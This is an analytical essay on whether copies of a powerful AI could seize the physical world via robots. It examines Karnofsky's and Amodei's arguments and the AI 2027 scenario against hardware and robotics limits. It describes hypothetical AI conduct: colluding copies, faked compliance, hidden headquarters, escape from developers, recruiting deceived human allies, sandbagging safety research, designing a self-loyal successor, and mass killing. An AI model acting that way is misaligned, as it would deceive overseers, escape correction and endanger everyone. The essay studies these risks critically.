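# Could copies of a powerful AI take control of the physical world through robots?

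## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse, whether or not anyone dies. In one much-discussed version, a company trains a powerful AI system and runs a very large number of copies of it in data centres. The copies work together, against the wishes of the people running them, and use factory arms, vehicles, drones, automated laboratories and perhaps humanoids to take control of the physical world. Where there are no machines, hired people can do the work. Nothing like this has happened, though people feared it before computers existed. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) traces the word "robot" to a Czech play of 1920 in which artificial workers rebel.

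A related term is "loss of control". *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, uses it only for situations in which AI systems operate outside set limits and humans cannot reliably bring them back through oversight, correction or shutdown. Other writers use it more loosely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies it to two security incidents of July 2026, one involving OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute, though neither came close to a takeover.

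### Weights, instances and data centres

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, which engineers call its weights. Training sets those numbers and is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent. Once the numbers exist, anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

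For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3 for anyone to download in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights, and the chipmaker AMD (2026) puts the file size at about 1.56 terabytes. A home computer's hard disk can hold that, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about twenty minutes. A second copy therefore costs almost nothing compared with the first.

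Running the copy requires specialised chips with enough fast memory to hold all of the model's weights. The model uses only a small part of them for each fragment of text, but that part changes from fragment to fragment. AMD spread the weights over eight of its GPUs, the type of processor that does most AI work, and they filled about two thirds of the memory on each. AMD's aim was only to get the model started and check its answers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips. For this reason, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) finds that anyone without such a machine can download the model but is still far from being able to use it.

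An instance, or copy, of a model is one running stream of work, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done so far. Several instances can share one set of weights in memory. AMD configured its eight chips to work on up to 64 sequences at once using the same loaded weights, so one machine could run 64 instances. Fewer fit when each one keeps a longer record. By AMD's figures, a single task of a million word-fragments needs about 14 gibibytes of working memory on every chip. At that length, the same machine would have room for perhaps half a dozen instances.

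Instances also run separately. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) notes that replicas of a model can process independent requests without synchronising updates to the model. Two instances start with the same weights and so, presumably, the same tendencies, but neither has any information about what the other is doing until a message passes between them.

The hardware sits in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with the power and cooling to run them. According to the research group Epoch AI, one large data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has as much computing power as roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its power capacity is about 1.1 gigawatts, around the output of a large nuclear reactor, and it cost $35 billion. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while computing capacity as a whole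 grew 2.6-fold. Even so, chips and electricity limit how many instances can run at any given moment, however easy it is to copy the file.

### How a distant model moves a robot

An actuator is anything that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a valve, a door lock, or the motor in a robot's elbow. Some actuators are so simple that they need only one command, which a model anywhere in the world can send. A machine that walks or handles objects needs a continuous flow of commands, and engineers often divide the work of producing them into three layers by speed.

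Helix 02, the company Figure's control system for its humanoid robots, is a clear example. At the top, a reasoning model interprets the scene and the instruction and produces steps, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. The next layer is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. Figure's version sets targets for the joints of the whole body 200 times a second. At the bottom, a small controller adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second to keep the robot upright. This description comes from *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure's account of its own product, but academic designs look similar. In *HEX* (2026), a VLA directs a humanoid's arms and hands and sends the lower body commands such as stand, walk or kneel. A faster controller turns the lower-body commands into motions that keep the robot balanced.

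The planning layer can be far from the robot because it is slow anyway. *LocalNav* (2026), a study of robot navigation, timed 475 requests to a large model in the cloud, and the answers took 10.9 seconds on average. Even a few tenths of a second of network delay makes no practical difference to a plan that takes that long. Developers can already use a planning model for robots over the internet, such as the one Hansen and Xu describe in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

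A robot cannot keep its balance with such a delay. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for each cycle. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in that time, so a server more than 100 kilometres away could not answer before the next cycle even if its computing took no time at all. Real networks are slower. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) assumes ten milliseconds each way for a data centre with a fast link, and Figure's controller would complete twenty cycles during that round trip. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) also warns that queues and network paths can make the timing of the whole loop unpredictable even when the model is fast enough. Moving this layer off the robot would gain little anyway, because Figure's controller has 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of Kimi K3, and fits easily on the robot.

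A VLA can run on the robot or on a remote computer. Jiang and colleagues calculated the time from camera image to movement command for π0, a widely used VLA. The model's computing alone took 53 milliseconds on a chip built for robots and 3 on a data-centre chip. With a wired connection and a fast link to the cloud, the remote total was 23 milliseconds, still faster than computing on board. Over a 4G connection to a remote data centre, the total rose to 273 milliseconds, or fewer than four updates a second; the researchers treat ten as acceptable. These calculations assume near-perfect software, and a real implementation reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. When both arrangements were measured for the navigation model in the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), it took 196 milliseconds through a remote server, with occasional spikes, and 204 on the robot. A VLA usually outputs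 several movements at once, so the robot can keep moving while it waits for the next set.

One pool of chips can serve many robots. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for factories, tested on a real robot arm and on up to 64 simulated robots sharing eight GPUs. The fast control loop and a safety rule stay on the robot. If a robot gets no answer in time, it falls back to a safe action, such as stopping, and after several misses in a row it calls for a human. Under a rule like that, anyone who cuts the link between the robots and their data centre brings the fleet to a halt. Robots that could carry on alone would need their models on board. Such models also exist, and *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents one for machines without an internet connection.

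### Acting from inside a data centre, and leaving it

An AI running in a data centre can send messages, pay contractors, write software or steer a robot from there, provided it has a network connection and the systems at the other end accept its commands. Teleoperation is the control of a machine from a distance, by a person or an AI. It works the same way whether or not the people running the AI know about it.

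Leaving is harder because someone or something has to copy the AI's weights to other hardware and run them there. Escape is the general word for an AI getting out of the computing environment where its operators meant it to stay, and leaving in this way is its strongest form. In weaker forms, a model breaks out of a test environment while its weights stay where they are, as some models did in 2026.

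The distinction matters because an AI inside its developer's systems has enormous hardware but can be switched off, while an escaped AI is beyond the developer's off switch but short of chips. A stolen model file the size of Kimi K3 needs a machine with eight or more top-end GPUs to run, and one such machine supports dozens of instances at best, far fewer than the scenario assumes. To reach those numbers again, an escaped AI would have to rent or steal hardware, or persuade someone to provide it. An intermediate possibility is that the AI could stay on the developer's hardware but run instances that its operators don't know about.

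### The links in the scenario

The full scenario depends on six conditions: the copies must have a motive to take control, cooperate with one another, be safe from shutdown, have access to machines, be able to do without human labour, and be strong enough to withstand human resistance.

To have a motive for taking control, the AI would have to be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not approve. It need not be malicious, because power can be useful for reaching some quite different goal. This is called instrumental power-seeking, and *SysAdmin* is designed to measure it. Instances of the AI would also have to cooperate, because a single instance can do about as much as one fast worker. Researchers call it collusion when instances cooperate towards an end that the people running them did not set. The collusion would have to last among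 a great many instances, any of which might report the rest.

An AI might become safe from shutdown by escaping, by hiding what it is doing until it is too late to stop it, or by becoming so useful that nobody dares to switch it off.

Rachman and colleagues count about 5 million industrial robots in use, but most repeat a single task, such as spraying cars. Humanoids are more versatile, but there are far fewer of them. Manufacturers shipped roughly 2,500 in 2024, and one forecast for 2026 is about 82,000. Humanoids are also unreliable. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. An AI could therefore have access to a robot without being able to do much with it.

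To take control, an AI would need independence from human labour, a requirement that is easy to overlook. People currently supply the electricity, replacement chips and repairs that data centres need. An AI that drove those people away before machines could do their work would not run for long. Some writers expect machines to become able to do this work through an industrial explosion, a rapid growth of physical production once robots and AI can build more robots with little human help. Finally, the AI would have to survive resistance. People who notice a takeover attempt can cut power lines, disconnect networks or send soldiers.

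Multiplying the probabilities of the steps on this list would not give a reliable probability of takeover, because the steps are not independent and some routes skip steps. Six independent steps with an 80 per cent chance each would have about a 26 per cent chance of all succeeding. But an AI able enough to evade shutdown is probably better at getting hold of robots as well. If companies and armies willingly hand over their robots because the AI runs them better than people do, it doesn't need to seize them. If it waits until people have automated the economy, it doesn't need to solve the labour problem itself. An AI that pays or deceives people into working for it can start with hardly any robots, although it depends on those people until it has machines to replace them.

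### "Could" and "would"

Whether an AI could take over and whether it would try are separate questions. Researchers usually call what a model can do its "capabilities" and how it tends to behave its "propensities". According to *SysAdmin*, loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control.

Motive bears on whether copies would take control. Access to machines, independence from human labour and strength against resistance bear almost entirely on whether they could, and engineers can study these without any view about what AI systems are like inside. Cooperation and safety from shutdown bear on both questions. For example, copies might be able to coordinate in secret but have no inclination to, or they might be inclined to but unable.

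Current tests do not reliably measure either capabilities or propensities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in some experiments models have performed worse during evaluations than in other settings. Whether an AI would try to take control also depends partly on whether it could succeed. A misaligned AI that could estimate its chances might behave well for as long as an attempt was likely to fail. Good behaviour by a system too weak to succeed is therefore only limited evidence about how a stronger one would behave.

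## The argument from millions of copies

According to one well-known argument, AI systems could win a conflict with humanity through sheer numbers, even if they were no cleverer than people. Holden Karnofsky set it out in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

In the essay, Karnofsky assumes without defending it that, for some reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. Because the argument assumes motive and cooperation, it addresses only whether such systems could succeed. Karnofsky suggests in a footnote that they might coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other.

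Earlier writers mostly imagined a single AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky cites, described one that could hack software across the world, manipulate people and invent cheap, overwhelming weapons. Karnofsky takes that possibility seriously but thinks the danger would exist even without it. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer.

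### How Karnofsky counts the copies

Since training is the expensive part, a developer that can afford it could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and that each running copy uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The compute used for training could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. Karnofsky gives looser figures of several hundred million copies, or 5 to 10 per cent. Either way, there would be over 100 times as many copies as people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

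Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. Karnofsky adjusted them to fit such AI arriving early, around 2036, and says the report's central assumptions would give even more copies.

An error in either input changes the number of copies by the same factor. If running each copy takes ten times as much computing, which is the report's central estimate, the total falls to 32 million, or 0.6 per cent of the working-age population. The total is the same if training instead takes only a tenth of the computing assumed. Both errors together would reduce it to 3 million, and both in the opposite direction would raise it to more than 30 billion. Oddly, an AI that took less computing to train would start with fewer copies, because its developer would need less hardware to create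 it.

Real training runs are still much smaller than the one in the essay. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it lists, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, that would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. *Counting AGIs* quotes a speaker who got a similar result for an older model, saying that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run something like 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words a second.

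Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy looks reasonable by comparison. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, or word fragment, and that chips achieve only 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed when they run models. A copy that produces 35 tokens a second would need between about 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second of rated capacity, a range that includes Karnofsky's 10¹⁴. The estimate of several hundred million copies therefore depends mainly on assuming a training run about 2,000 times larger than Grok 4's.

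Readers of the essay also objected that a developer that rented its computers and spent its whole budget on training would have no money left to run copies. One reply was that a developer that had raised so much money for a speculative project could probably raise it again once the project had worked. That seems right, but the copies would then arrive over months of new spending rather than on the day training ended.

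Human workers would far outnumber even 317 million copies, so Karnofsky's argument relies on the number of copies growing. The copies would earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips, until there were perhaps billions. However, they could only rent chips that exist, and factories take time to make more. Efficiency could improve faster than the chip supply. A study listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

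### What existing hardware could run

Recent estimates start from actual chips, and they vary widely with the method used. For OpenAI alone, Epoch AI arrived at about 7 million "digital workers" in late 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and divided that by one worker's daily output. If a person's thoughts amount to 240,000 tokens in a working day, the result is 80 million workers. If a worker's output is instead measured by the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that would fill a person's day, the result is 2.4 to 24 million. Dividing the computing power of the hardware by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000. The results of these three methods differ by up to a factor of 800.

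The number of copies that can run at once also depends heavily on the length of their jobs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models about 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing supply at the end of 2025. These chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when running the open model Kimi K2.6 and answering short requests. If every request came with 128,000 tokens of earlier material, as long agent jobs can, the output would fall to 500 million tokens a second. At 35 tokens a second per instance, that would support at most 570 million instances in the first case and 14 million in the second.

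*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips manufacturers could build with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. According to Epoch AI's summary of the full report, those chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents don't sleep, those running the most capable models would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods starts from the revenue of AI providers, so it reflects how much AI work customers buy, which may be well below what the chips could do.

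By 2027, the world's hardware could run about as many instances as Karnofsky expected from one developer around 2036, though today's models cannot yet do everything a remote worker can. But his figure is for copies of a single system, and the world's chips belong to many companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing in 2025. If that combined share held and the three companies split it evenly, each could run between about 2 and 17 million top-tier agents on the hardware that Li and Bye describe. That would still be a huge workforce, but reaching the hundreds of millions would require different companies' models to cooperate, which is a stronger assumption than cooperation among copies of one model.

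### Human allies, faked work and the "AI headquarters"

Karnofsky accepts that a takeover would be harder because people could switch off the servers. In an appendix, he describes ways AIs might get round this. He uses them to illustrate what a large population of AIs could do, and his argument doesn't rely on any one of them.

At first, companies run the AIs in huge numbers because it is profitable, involve them in high-level decisions, and perhaps let them operate cars, robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave themselves while their numbers grow. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on the government and waits for a real chance. People occasionally notice an AI misbehaving, but the world doesn't give up AI because of it.

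Most of the servers are in a few places, though, and people could attack those places or shut them down if the plan became obvious. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots or weapons. They might get one through human allies, won over by deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. The AIs would give these people inventions or instructions for making money, and the people would rent servers and buy property. The site would legally belong to humans, so the authorities may find nothing wrong with it.

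AIs could also fake compliance. If they found security holes in their own company's systems, they could make every copy appear to be working for the company while many pursued their own plans, with the company's server farm as their headquarters. If AIs already operated enough military equipment, they could openly defend territory or make a deal with a government to protect it.

Once the headquarters exists, the AIs there earn money, buy more computers and build more factories, until people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs also get help from people, who may not know the purpose, to manufacture large numbers of robots with hidden access that lets the AIs take control later. Finally, the AIs at the headquarters and throughout the economy act together. People could shut down the AIs they caught taking part, but they would then struggle to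 get much use out of their own servers and robots, while the AIs at the headquarters would still have all of theirs.

Karnofsky thinks AI would still be dangerous if people deployed it cautiously. If they ran only a few human-level AIs and left most of the world's computing power for other uses, a single AI that broke into enough servers could make a few copies of itself. It could also recruit some allies, earn money and rent more machines, and it would face little competition for those machines.

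Recruiting allies is the easiest part to believe because it needs no new technology. Faked compliance is harder to judge. A company pays for its chips and electricity and would want to know how they were used, especially when computing is scarce. Epoch AI found that proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a fixed model grew 3.4-fold. Copies that did the company's work badly or slowly might attract attention for commercial reasons before anyone suspected a plot. But an AI that allocated the computing could hide a good deal.

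Size is a problem for a hidden headquarters. Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground. Based on Epoch AI's figures for Blackwell chips, which come in racks of 72, a million instances answering short requests would need roughly 85 racks, which would fit in an ordinary building. But months of planning and engineering would require each instance to work with a long record, and a million of those would need roughly 3,400 racks, or about 240,000 chips. That is a very large data centre, which would also need a lot of power and cooling. More efficient models would need fewer chips. Still, for most of the scenario, the hundreds of millions of copies that make the AIs formidable would run on hardware that people control, and only a small minority would be safe from shutdown.

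### Bodies, rival AIs and warning signs

Karnofsky answers several objections, beginning with the objection that AIs lack bodies. He argues that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money. He compares them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and says people on Earth would be right to worry. The analogy shows that a great deal of harm is possible without being present, but it makes the AIs' position look stronger than it would be. People on another planet would have their own hands, farms and power stations, and nobody on Earth could unplug them, while AIs would depend on electricity and repairs from the people they were fighting. The reply therefore explains how AIs could do damage better than it explains how they could stay in control afterwards.

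Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one system could overpower the others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs offers no protection if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against them. Only the total numbers and resources on each side would then matter. This follows from his premise, but the premise assumes so much of the conclusion that the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that rival AIs would unite. A reader commented that even a small difference in goals might prevent two powerful systems from cooperating, and that competition among AIs might give people time to react. A reply under the essay concedes that there is no clear answer, but suggests that AIs developed by very similar processes might be more like one another than like humans. A later section covers experiments on whether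 copies of a model cooperate.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to act together and win. The same reader countered that people who saw a takeover coming might start fighting just as quickly, and with fewer divisions than in a civil war, because nearly everyone would lose from it. The reader did not think this settled the matter, given humanity's mixed record on global problems. The outcome seems to depend on whether the signs are clear enough to act on. The scattered incidents in Karnofsky's story each have an innocent explanation, such as a bug or unusual conditions, and companies did not stop using AI after models broke out of test environments in 2026. An unmistakable sign, such as inspectors being refused entry to a site, might produce a much stronger response,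 but in the story it comes late.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He introduced the phrase in 2024 to describe what he calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks. The resources used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

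The argument is similar to Karnofsky's, but it relies on workers being better and faster rather than very numerous. Speed and number are partly interchangeable, since a million instances at 50 times human speed do as much thinking in a day as 50 million at human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that the next section describes, predicts about a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of a leading company's computing.

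Amodei then asks how a national security adviser should assess 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He answers that this country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", by military means or through influence, if it chose to. For him, the key question is how likely it is to choose this, and he rejects the view that it inevitably would. A later section covers that part of his argument.

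He regards the AIs' lack of bodies as the best counterargument and gives several replies. The AIs could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars. They could also speed up robotics research or build their own fleet of robots. He also doubts that control requires a physical presence at all, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that the AIs could get large numbers of people to act for them in the physical world by manipulating or paying them.

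These replies apply at different times. Self-driving cars are already on the road, but they can do little more than carry things, block streets or hit people, and they cannot replace a failed transformer. Faster research and a purpose-built fleet could in principle provide machines that can do such repairs, but only after someone has designed them, tested them and built the factories. Until then, the AIs would need the paid workers mentioned in Amodei's footnote. Hiring them requires only money and a plausible reason, and most need never know who the client is. The footnote is therefore the most immediate of Amodei's replies, although it leaves the AIs dependent on workers who can refuse, make mistakes, or talk to the police.

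### What faster thinking does not speed up

In Amodei's own definition, the response time of the physical world, or of the software the AI uses, may limit the AI. He had discussed such limits at more length in 2024, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). His example is an air force with no spare planes, which gains little from recruiting more pilots. He proposed asking what a task requires besides intelligence, and which of those things runs short when intelligence is plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of his argument, lists five limits: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to be involved, and physical laws cannot be changed.

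Suppose that developing a new robot takes six months of thinking and six months of getting parts, assembling them and running tests. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in under two days, but the project still takes just over six months. Thinking a million times faster would save less than two more days.

Extra copies can shorten the wait only where the work can be done in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might let them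 rebuild the line faster, but developing these tools would itself take research and time.

A million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work and combine their results. Trammell expects AI instances to be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share records without years of training. Their similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He thinks Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. A million copies checking a takeover plan could therefore all overlook the same flaw.

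In Karnofsky's story, speed would therefore help the AIs most with work done entirely on computers, such as finding security holes or planning, and in the first hours of a crisis, when officials have to wake up, confer and agree on what is happening. It would help them least with building the factories, power supplies and robots they would need before they could do without people.

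## Two detailed scenarios: AI 2027 and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Karnofsky and Amodei list several ways in which AIs could get hold of machines. Two longer works each describe a single scenario from start to finish, and the two scenarios are nearly opposite. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, the AI stays at the company that built it, and governments and businesses build robots for it. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI escapes from its developer and has to rely on money, software and people it has deceived until it has machines of its own.

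### The race ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote "AI 2027" as a forecast, with dates and numbers, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In October 2027 the story splits into a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control, and a "race" ending, which the authors found more plausible.

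By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4. They think roughly 50 times as fast as people and are better at AI research than any human. Training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks, and rewarded honesty only where graders could check it, so the model treats the company's rules as obstacles. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to some copies and those copies get better at safety tasks. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

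Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain believes the new model follows the company's rules. Agent-5 gives such good advice that by December 2027 senior officials spend hours a day talking to it. It could perhaps attempt a coup at this point, but it waits because people could still switch it off and have more physical power, including nuclear weapons.

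In 2028 DeepCent's model, which has misaligned goals, recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs agree to support each other's interests against humans, and each persuades its country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. America and China both create special economic zones, where the government waives regulations and the AI plans the factories. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay, and Agent-5 directs their work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones use most of their new capacity to build more. By the end of the year they produce a million robots a month.

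In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs design. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, although the public believes it will serve both nations. The zones spread around the world, and by early 2030 robots and factories fill them and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into inhabited areas. After about three months it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

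The killing is the least certain part of AI 2027. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50 per cent, because keeping them alive would take very few of its resources. He also placed the point of no return at the end of 2027, a year before robots arrive in large numbers. By his account, then, the AI gains control through people's trust rather than through robots, which later allow it to do without people.

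### Why Agent-4 does not escape

Agent-4 could probably escape, since an earlier model in the story, Agent-2, already seems able to break into other servers and install copies of itself there. On AXRP, Lifland explained that Agent-4 has little reason to try, because the leading companies control most of the powerful chips and an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside. The further it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and organise against it. An AI that stays and proves useful enough ends up making the company's strategic decisions and then advising the government. *AI 2027*'s own short version adds that the AI has little difficulty getting itself widely deployed, since people wanted that anyway.

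Lifland named some exceptions. An AI that couldn't pass its goals on to its successor would lose everything by waiting, so it might as well try to leave. The same would be true if rival companies had trustworthy AIs that could prove it was misaligned. He also thought a sufficiently capable AI might skip the race for computing power, attack people with a biological weapon, and bargain with the survivors for the help it still needed. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a similar scenario.

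### Where the million robots a month come from

*AI 2027* gives its most explicit arithmetic in the slowdown ending, where the robot build-up starts earlier in 2028 than in the race ending. American factories make about a million cars a month. *AI 2027* estimates that a company that bought and converted a tenth of those factories might make 100,000 robots a month, about one for every car they used to produce. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy the factories with a fraction of a per cent of its shares. Production of all kinds of new robots, including humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line equipment, is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of 2028. In the race ending, production reaches that level about six months later.

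AI 2027 takes as its precedent the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. It assumes that the conversion would go about five times faster with a million superintelligent AIs in charge. The AIs could tell each worker by phone which part to install where, and track every supplier's deliveries. AI 2027 cites a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, but says it discounts this evidence heavily and would otherwise have predicted much faster growth.

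AI 2027 also estimates how quickly a robot economy could double. It compares Tesla's Shanghai factory with the Empire State Building, which has about 2.8 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh roughly 600,000 tons. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in well under a year. AI 2027 infers that a fully robotic economy might also reproduce itself in less than a year. For the zones of 2028, it suggests a doubling time of about a year if the zones had to supply themselves, and less while they can trade with the human economy. Today's world economy takes around twenty years to double.

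Weight is a poor guide here. The Shanghai factory assembles parts and steel made in other factories, and the calculation leaves out the weight of those factories and of the mines, power stations and chip plants that support them. A car factory also can't build another car factory. AI 2027 says that the robot economy would depend on human mines and suppliers at first, but the estimate shows only that final assembly is fast, which is probably not the step that would slow the AIs down.

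A million robots a month is below current production if every kind of robot counts. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots, 16 million drones, about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Twelve million robots a year would be about a quarter of the combined total, or 750 times the output of humanoids. The difficulty of meeting the forecast therefore depends on what share of the million could do a construction worker's or an electrician's job, and the forecast doesn't break the number down by type of robot.

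### What AI 2027 takes for granted

The race ending in AI 2027 requires every condition listed in the first section, but AI 2027 argues for some much more fully than for others. It explains in detail how training might produce a misaligned model, but has no method for estimating how likely this is. Lifland said on AXRP that most of the team already expected misalignment when they began, and that he is confused about the chances of alignment going well. He recalled giving the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

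AI 2027 gives less argument for why the copies would cooperate. It treats the Agent-4 copies as a single collective, much as people speak of a company, and supposes that the collective wants to survive even though its individual members don't mind being shut down. In the slowdown ending, much depends on how the copies communicate. The committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can only send one another messages in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers then question isolated copies about the same piece of work. The copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

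AI 2027 also supposes that by 2027 the best models will reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read, which it calls "neuralese". When the authors wrote it, they knew of no leading company that had built this into its best models. AI 2027 says that if the models that automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more hopeful.

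Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also asked Lifland why Agent-4 succeeds at its first attempt to give an AI the goals it intends, when humans find this so hard. Lifland agreed that the difficulty for humans and the difficulty for Agent-4 are probably related. But he estimated that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much skilled effort into the problem as human researchers could, and it slows other research down to gain time. He also suggested that an AI might find it easier to pass on goals it already has than humans find it to instil new ones. Filan pointed out that Agent-5's goal is to protect Agent-4, which is not Agent-4's own goal, and Lifland accepted that this second argument probably doesn't apply to the story. That leaves the amount of effort, which would help only if effort can solve the problem within a few weeks.

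Filan also asked why an AI so far ahead of humanity would wait more than two years to act. Lifland answered that the AI loses almost nothing by waiting, while acting before it can survive without human workers could be fatal to it. He admitted that it is a bit odd for the AI to be sure that people won't take back control but unsure that it can support itself, and said that he and his co-authors had not thought much about the exact timing.

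The assumption in *AI 2027* that has held up worst is that one company would be clearly ahead. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. Lifland said that OpenAI seemed to have such a lead when the authors started writing in early 2024, and that changing the premise later would have meant rewriting everything after it. He now thinks a close race is more likely. In January 2026 the authors' organisation published a variant by Steven Veld, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. In it, an AI arranges its own escape and makes it look like a Chinese theft. Lifland was unsure whether competition makes an AI takeover more or less likely. Rivals could use their own AIs to look for rogue ones, but a government might still rely mainly on one company's system, and several misaligned AIs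 might cooperate.

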